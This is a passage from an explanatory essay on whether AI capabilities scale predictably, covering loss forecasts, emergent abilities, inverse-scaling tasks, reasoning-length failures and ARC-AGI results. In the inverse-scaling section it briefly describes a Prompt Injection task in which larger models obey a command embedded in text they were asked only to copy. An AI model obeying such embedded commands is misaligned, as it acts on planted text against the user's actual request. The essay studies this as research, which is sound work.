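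Some of that range came from poor optimisation, because the usual procedure did not always find the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. The ranges would be much narrower in terms of loss, again because the curve is so shallow. A forecast of the loss at a given compute is therefore more reliable than a forecast of the compute needed for a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose publishing the whole range of predictions from near-best fits, which would give researchers a much better basis for setting the margin in advance.

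A close fit to small models also doesn't show which formula to trust for larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a newer one on a large set of runs. Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5% of the variation and the newer one 99.8%, but Chinchilla's error was about three times as large in predicting the loss of bigger models. For the furthest extrapolations on the same data, the two errors were nearly equal.

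Readers often can't check any of these choices. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or saved models. Most did not report testing their law in any meaningful way, and only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Scaling laws have done well in a few careful tests, but there is much less evidence for them than the number of published curves suggests.

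### Scarce and repeated text

Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models for less than one epoch (a full pass through the data), so their formula describes learning from fresh text. It implies that adding parameters always lowers the loss, however little text there is. That is false when developers reuse a small dataset many times, because a large model can start to memorise it.

Kaplan and colleagues had already tested this by training on fixed portions of their dataset and stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. With a small portion, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit, learning details of the training text that did not help elsewhere. A formula that combined parameters and data predicted most of these results well, but it failed for the smallest portion, about 20 million tokens. In the data behind Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs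 that fitted badly, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues disclosed that they left these five runs out of their main fit.

Loss can rise and then fall again as models grow, a pattern called double descent. Unlike an ordinary power law, Caballero and colleagues' formula can fit such a curve in translation models. Other researchers have changed the Chinchilla formula to allow for repeated text, and Li and colleagues describe versions in which the repeats have diminishing value.

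These results refute the claim that more parameters alone will keep lowering the loss. They don't refute the claim that loss falls when parameters and fresh data grow together, but the amount of data required grows quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. At the same rate of growth, the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 850 trillion. If developers cannot find that much useful text, the law may still be correct, but it will no longer predict what they can achieve by adding compute. A claim about future models should therefore include a forecast of the data supply or use a curve that accounts for repeated data.

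### Algorithms whose advantage depends on scale

A better training method can change the slope of the curve as well as its height. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given loss at every scale, the curve shifts but keeps its slope. If the saving grows with scale, the new curve is steeper, and experiments on small models understate the benefit for large ones.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and a 28th as much at 10^17. The paper extrapolated this trend to a 91-fold reduction in compute at the scale of the first transformers. It also estimated that Chinchilla's way of dividing compute was no better than Kaplan and colleagues' at around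 10^20 FLOP, but reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten or more at the largest scales. That helps explain how a mistaken rule could look adequate in small experiments and waste compute in larger ones.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may follow the same pattern. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold compute saving at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold saving at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the advantage, but both found that it grows with compute. Other advantages shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, found that removing poor text helps when compute is limited but hurts when there is enough of it. A developer who chose a recipe by testing small models would keep the filter, and the large model would do worse than it would have without it, even if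 its loss exactly followed the curve predicted for filtered data.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, but that the factor would have been only 155 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Advocates of scaling can point out that most of the gain depended on having more compute, and critics can reply that more compute would have helped much less without the transformer. A curve through successive record-setting models combines the effects of scale with changes in the training recipe. It can keep falling smoothly even if the curve for each recipe has begun to flatten, so the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 test the loss version of the hypothesis only where the recipe stayed the same.

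## Training experiments: can task scores and new abilities be predicted?

Marin's forecast of the loss of its 25-billion-parameter model was off by only 0.2%, but the model's abilities were much harder to forecast. The model solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated from the scores of smaller models in the usual way, and its forecast was 12 points too low, even using models trained with a tenth of the 25-billion-parameter model's compute.

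### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden score

Many tests count an answer only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n tokens right is

p^n = e^(−n × loss)

with the loss in nats on the tokens of the correct answer. For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact answers |
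|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

Cutting the loss from 0.69 to 0.22 adds only 11 points to the score, while the much smaller cut from 0.22 to 0.03 adds 63. The weakest model solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems, and its developers might conclude that it could not do the task. Scores on long answers tend to follow this pattern, although real errors are not independent, since a slip early in a calculation often spoils the rest.

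### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 many researchers took such jumps as a sign that scale brings abilities nobody can foresee. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but the one trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did far better. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute clearly beat guessing.

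Early failures on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is being used, were misleading. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without that change. Anyone who had said the earlier models needed more scale would have been right, but this would count as a successful prediction only if they had named the amount of compute beforehand.

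Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change. A version of PaLM smaller than GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA beat chance on 14 tasks where those two models scored close to chance. Better training data may explain this. A forecast that an ability will appear at a certain scale therefore applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe may produce the ability at a smaller scale.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they used many more test problems, even the small models got some answers exactly right, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula above implies.

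Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created a jump on purpose by training small networks to reconstruct pictures. Larger networks did this steadily better, but their scores jumped when a picture counted as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff.

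They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. A jump in exact answers can matter whatever causes it. If a model copies an account number with one wrong digit, the payment fails or goes to a stranger. For someone who needs exact answers, a model that gives them 74% of the time is far more useful than one that gives them 11% of the time, even if loss fell smoothly between the two models.

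A smooth curve also does not by itself make scores predictable. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the emergent tasks and found that loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise sharply. The table above shows one reason. Suppose each model from the second row onwards has ten times the compute of the one before, and a forecaster has seen only the models with per-token accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90. The loss fell by 53% between them, so the forecaster expects it to fall by 53% again, which would give a per-token accuracy of 0.951 and 61% exact answers. The third model reaches 0.97 and scores 74%, so an error of about two points in per-token accuracy produces an error of 13 points in the score.

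### Jumps that a change of metric may not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that the smoother metrics may not measure the ability in question. On a multiple-choice test, a model has to tell the right option from the wrong ones, but its Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without its learning to do this. Suppose there are four options and each is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though it can't tell which option is right either.

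According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities*, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), emergent abilities appear once pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, which remains even when abilities are measured with continuous metrics. This is a reason to state the new-abilities version of the hypothesis in terms of loss rather than parameter count.

Some jumps in ability have nothing to do with scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Researchers can work out that number beforehand, so they can predict the jump. Working out how many layers a transformer would need to write a legal brief is much harder.

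Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of whether small models could add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, some models did well and the rest did badly, with few in between. If researchers train only one model at each size, they may see a jump when a run happens to land in the better group, or a smooth curve if every run lands in the same group. A forecast for a single large model should therefore give a probability.

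### Forecasts of named scores

In its HumanEval forecast, OpenAI avoided the problem of sudden jumps in scores by predicting the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, which behaves much like a loss. Most people would instead quote the ordinary average pass rate, which can differ widely between models with the same average logarithm. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves one 1% of the time and the other always, but their ordinary averages are 10% and about 50%.

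The forecast succeeded, but it covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become common. A forecast that outsiders can read before the result is more convincing than one registered inside a company.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did publish their forecasts in advance. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. The largest, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. With the factors reduced to one number S, their method is

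log(score / (1 − score)) = a + b · S

S = θ · log C + ν

Here C is training compute, and a and b describe the task. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, so models from two families trained with the same compute can have different scores.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 larger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With so many models, scores that had seemed to jump followed steep but smooth curves, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where scores would rise. Ruan and colleagues published the fitted curves in May 2024. When they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the forecasts on the four tasks held up.

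This is good evidence that abilities rise together, but weaker evidence that compute predicts them. Researchers calculate S from a model's scores on the standard tests, so they can't measure it until the model has been trained. Forecasts from compute alone, with all the families pooled, were much less accurate. Within each family, S rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer could estimate it in advance from the family's smaller models, but the September check did not test this.

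*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* takes account of post-training by estimating the best scores models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits a curve that 98% of models should fall below and checks it against models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so nobody could have predicted the next generation's scores from the amount of pretraining compute.

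Even the four successes are weaker evidence about scale than they seem. The curves' predictions of the share of models below them were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, but a single cutoff that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. The check also covered only the range of compute used to fit the curves, so it tested whether the relationship lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

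### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer among all possible text. On one set of science questions, this was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share dropped to about 40% when the right answer's probability was measured only relative to the other options. Marking the most probable option right or wrong weakened the link further.

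Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.6, it answers wrongly. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale on each question, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, also depends on the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the lost predictability.

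### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related task scores to loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve. Scores on the others were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, changed direction or got worse as loss fell.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one body of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in one study but rose steadily in another. The 39% figure comes from one study's models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make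 forecasts more reliable.

The figure is also less exact than it looks, because Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical rule for how closely a task had to follow the curve. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws?*, Robertson (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model sort the same 46 graphs. With a very strict prompt, o3 labeled three tasks predictable. With prompts closer to the original definition, it labeled between 23 and 30 predictable, and one of those prompts gave 24 on one run and 30 on another. The model's labels are not ground truth either, but they show how much the count depends on the person or program reading the graphs.

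Still, one task counted as predictable under every labelling, and 16 tasks, more than a third of the total, counted as predictable under none. Those 16 include all nine tasks without a trend and all four that got worse. Robertson suggests fixing a numerical threshold for how well the curve must fit. That would settle the count, but a forecaster would also have to show that the curve predicts a larger model's score.

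Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the earlier study found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. Forecasting the average helps someone who wants to know whether a larger model will be better overall, but not a safety team that needs to know whether it will be able to do a particular dangerous task.

Loss can be useful even when nobody can predict task scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size or design differs. A developer could then use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The finding does not cover models from different companies, because their training data differ.

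### Forecasting a score that is still near zero

A new ability is hardest to forecast while every existing model scores about zero, since there is no trend to extend. In November 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by giving models hints. They showed the models either the beginning of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, they blended the model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Without hints, models in Marin's family scored near zero on GSM8K until they were trained with about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

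More help raised scores in much the same way as more compute, so one formula could describe both:

score = σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃)

C is training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The full version has three more constants that allow for a minimum and a maximum score. Researchers fit the constants to the scores of small models given different amounts of help. They then predict the large model's score without help by setting H to zero and C to that model's compute.

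Van Adrichem and colleagues used the blending method on models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and predicted the large model's score of 25.9% to within three points, although the large model had used a thousand times more compute. The standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. They also tried the other two kinds of hint on several model families and on harder tests, including competition mathematics. Across all these forecasts, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

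This is the strongest evidence so far that an ability can be predicted from small models that do not yet show it. But the larger models already existed, so the test was less demanding than Marin's recorded forecast of the loss. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model, so nobody could use it to predict when AI will solve an unsolved problem. The main comparison measures how well the method predicts abilities that arrive. It left out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, so it does not show how often the method would predict an ability that does not arrive.

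### Which forms of the task-score version have passed

The results differ so much because the studies tested different claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise predictably on problems that smaller models sometimes solve | OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-4 | Passed for most groups of problems; missed on the easiest |
| A model's score on one task follows from its scores on others | Ruan and colleagues' check on 20 newer models | Passed, but the forecasts needed scores from the finished models |
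| Pretraining compute fixes the best score that post-training can reach | *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* | Held on four of six benchmarks; failed on mathematics |
| Scores on every task follow a simple curve as loss falls | Lourie and colleagues (2025), with Robertson's reanalysis | Failed on at least 16 of 46 tasks |
| Small models' ordinary scores predict a score that is still near zero | Van Adrichem and colleagues, without hints | Failed by 12 to 13 points on GSM8K |
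| Small models' scores with hints predict it | Van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | Came within 3 points on GSM8K, in hindsight |

So the task-score version is false for tasks in general. It has held up when researchers chose a suitable task and measure beforehand and already had models that were partly successful at the task.

### What a test of new abilities would have to name

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for preregistered predictions of new abilities, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives a small-scale example. Howe trained 30 tiny transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an invented language. Each learned to copy a repeated sequence about 975 training steps after part of the network began to track the previous token. Before training any new models, Howe registered a fixed rule that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after this early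 sign. The rule was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a new language.

Howe then tried to break the rule with ten runs in another invented language, where tracking the previous token was useful for a different reason and the models could not learn to copy. The rule wrongly predicted copying in all ten. A stricter rule, which also required an early sign in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so the fixed number of steps does not hold for every training recipe. These forecasts concern when an ability appears during one small model's training, not how large a model must be to have it. But a test of the new-abilities version needs the same precautions, including cases in which the forecaster expects failure.

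A forecaster would have to name the task, its scoring rule, the pass mark and the scale. They would also have to fix the training recipe, limit prompts and attempts, and show that current models score near chance. For example, a laboratory could publish 500 new problems of one kind and show that its models trained with 10^25 FLOP solve fewer than 1% of them. It could predict, with 90% confidence, that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and the same recipe will solve between 30% and 50% on the first attempt. It could also publish a second set of problems that it expects the new model will still fail to solve.

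A miss on one set would not refute a forecast made with 90% confidence, so the laboratory should make many forecasts. If it published 50 ranges at that confidence, about 45 should contain the actual result, and 30 would be a clear failure. All 50 results come from the same model, so one unlucky training run could make many forecasts miss together, and the laboratory would also have to say how it will allow for such shared errors.

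## Tasks on which larger models do no better

A single task on which larger models do no better can refute the all-tasks version, but the sufficiency version is harder to refute. Suppose its advocate expects general AI by 10^29 FLOP. Flat scores on a task count against that claim only if general AI needs the task and the scores stay flat up to 10^29 FLOP with every method on the advocate's list in use. A model that is bad at misquoting proverbs on request might still do a chemist's job, but one that couldn't figure out an unfamiliar machine without instructions probably couldn't. Researchers have tested models on tasks similar to these two.

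### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. Entrants submitted at least 300 test items, a case for why the task mattered, and graphs showing larger GPT-3 models doing worse at it. The organisers then ran the tasks on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants had no access to, so that nobody could win with items that only GPT-3 models got wrong. Training compute in the contest ranged from roughly 10^18 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of the items, because a wrong answer key can make scores fall as models improve. On every task, people agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

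Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes. The organisers did not award the larger prizes because no entry had shown convincingly that the failure it identified would matter in the real world.

One winner, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models know the proverb better and more often choose "fonder", which is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by what they thought had caused the decline:

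| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | What larger models tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from the training text | Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Follow the habit instead of the instructions |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Reject a valid inference that people often get wrong |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Do the easier task |
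| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Copy an accidental pattern in the examples |

Modus Tollens is weaker evidence than some of the other tasks because the right answer is always "yes", so a model that leans towards "no" scores zero however good it is at logic. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0% on it. Even so, scores on these tasks fell as models grew in most of the model families, which refutes Branwen's claim that "everything gets better as it gets larger" for the range of compute the contest covered.

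### Curves that turned upward

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on the same eleven tasks. The largest version of PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As PaLM got larger, its scores still fell on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

One explanation, which its proponents call speculative, is that scores fall when models can do only part of a task and recover when they can do all of it. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't handle the format, so it answers at random and gets about half the questions right. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it answers "dog" and scores below half. A large enough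 model accounts for the "not", and its score recovers. This explanation gives an advocate of the scaling hypothesis a reason to expect a recovery, but no way to calculate the scale at which it will come.

"Recovered" also overstates some of the results. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction. GPT-4 scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model.

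The Prompt Injection task asks a model to copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves, without obeying it. Loss improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then got worse, as they became better at following commands and started to obey the one in the sentence. A forecaster who had seen only the small models would have predicted steady improvement.

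Performance depended on the prompt as well as on scale. When Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt, three of PaLM's four falling curves became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, PaLM scored nearly 100% on Modus Tollens at every size. These results make it hard to argue that the tasks need something that language models can't have, although a failed forecast that specified the original prompt still counts as failed.

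### Truthfulness and reliability

TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, was a forerunner of the contest. Larger models gave fewer correct answers, which McKenzie and colleagues attributed to imitation, since a model that predicts human text well will also predict the misconceptions in it. Wei and colleagues later listed TruthfulQA among the tasks with U-shaped curves. But OpenAI's GPT-4 report suggests that post-training helped more than size, because GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at these questions before post-training and much better afterward. This is evidence against the claim that a bigger pretraining run would have been enough, but not against a sufficiency claim that includes post-training among its methods.

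*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), found that early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more post-training got more questions right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and they still made mistakes on questions that people find easy.

A larger model that gives more right answers but also more wrong ones may or may not have improved, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, while a large one gets 60 right and 38 wrong and declines two. The large model has twice the accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses two, the small model scores −10 and the large one −16. Someone who claims that every task improves with scale therefore has to say how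 wrong answers are scored. Zhou and colleagues' models differed in post-training as well as size, and training a model to be helpful could by itself make it less willing to decline.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Nadella's "new scaling law" concerned the compute a model uses while answering, and performance can also fall as that compute increases. Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks on which reasoning models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were very simple counting questions with a distracting detail. For example, one prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, mentions a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and asks how many fruits you have. When they reasoned longer, some models tried to use the 61%.

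These tasks refute the claim that more reasoning helps with everything. They don't show how often it hurts, because Gema and colleagues designed them so that it would. Longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 problems from five ordinary benchmarks. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9% for the science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 11.3% for a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Limiting the length of the answers reversed the ranking.

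Luck could account for part of that 8%. If two equally good models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the smaller one will be right where the larger is wrong on 16% of the questions. Averaging over many models makes such chance results rarer, and the paper reports that the differences are statistically significant. But the large effect it reports, 1.34 standard deviations, probably overstates the gap, because the problems were singled out for the larger models' failures on them. Testing the same 115 problems on models that weren't used to select them would give a fairer estimate.

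### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek's V3, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the rules. On easy puzzles the direct models did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones the reasoning models did better. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero.

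Many readers took this as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests were at fault. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, writing them out would use about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models were marked wrong for not solving them. When asked instead for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks.

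Even when the solutions fit within the output limit, accuracy can collapse before the puzzles exceed a model's reasoning ability. By the formula for answers that must be right at every step, a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will complete 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The *Comment* correctly answers that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty, but this concedes that the model found a short puzzle hard. The larger problem with using these results against scaling is that Shojaee and colleagues varied the size of the puzzle, not the size of the model. Their curves show where the models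 of early 2025 failed, but can't show whether models with more compute would fail at the same puzzle sizes.

### ARC-AGI: a test designed to resist scale

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For five years this was the best example of a task that scale did not solve. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, a far larger model, reached only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%. Chollet concluded that scaling up pretraining does not by itself produce flexible intelligence.

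A rise from 0% to 10% is slow, but it is still an improvement. An answer counts only if every cell is right. On a grid of 100 cells, a model that gets each cell right 97% of the time, independently, would score 5%. At 98% it would score 13%, and at 99.9% it would score 90%. So the low scores could have hidden steady progress. But there may also have been very little progress, because a model can get most cells right by copying the input without finding the rule.

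Other methods eventually raised the scores sharply. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The same model had scored 5% when it answered directly, though on different puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute for answering, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

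*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version of the benchmark in March 2026. If so, the claim that pretraining alone will solve every task has failed over the whole range of compute developers have tried. Amodei's statement of the sufficiency version includes reinforcement learning, so this result does not refute it.

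Size mattered even less on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles released in 2025. The winner of that year's contest scored 24% with a model of only four billion parameters, which its makers trained on artificial puzzles and adjusted further during the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%. On a separate public leaderboard, a model with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored 35.69%.

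### How ARC-AGI-3 fell in six months

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closest to the unfamiliar machine. It consists of small video games with no instructions, and the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. For each level that the model completes, its score is roughly

(human's number of actions ÷ model's number of actions)²

A model that completes a level in twice as many actions as a typical person scores 25% on it. The foundation stops a model at five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. Later levels carry more weight. The best score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so it failed levels that make up at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

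The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The curve could have looked flat until July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on ARC Prize's standard harness with 81.2%.

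The test harness caused part of the early failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the foundation's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted the change because the settings were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

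The harness can't explain the whole rise, because scores on the standard one rose too. Neither can extra thinking time, because Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting when its reasoning was retained. The rest must come from differences between the models, which could be larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, or practice on similar games. OpenAI has not published enough to tell these apart. The result therefore removes an objection to the sufficiency version, but it doesn't show that scale caused the improvement.

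In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) counted the result as another win for symbolic methods, because the model kept notes on each game in a compact symbolic code. But according to ARC Prize, Astra devised the code while it played. An advocate of scaling would expect a well-trained network to pick up useful symbols without anyone building them in, so the notes aren't evidence for either side. Marcus and ARC Prize agree that the score does not prove general intelligence. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

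### Which failures lasted

| Task | Claimed failure | Scale tested | Did it persist? | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Larger models judge a bet by its outcome | Up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP | No | A larger, newer model (GPT-4) |
| Memo Trap | Larger models complete the famous phrase | Up to GPT-4 (compute undisclosed) | Yes | An example with reasoning reduced it in PaLM |
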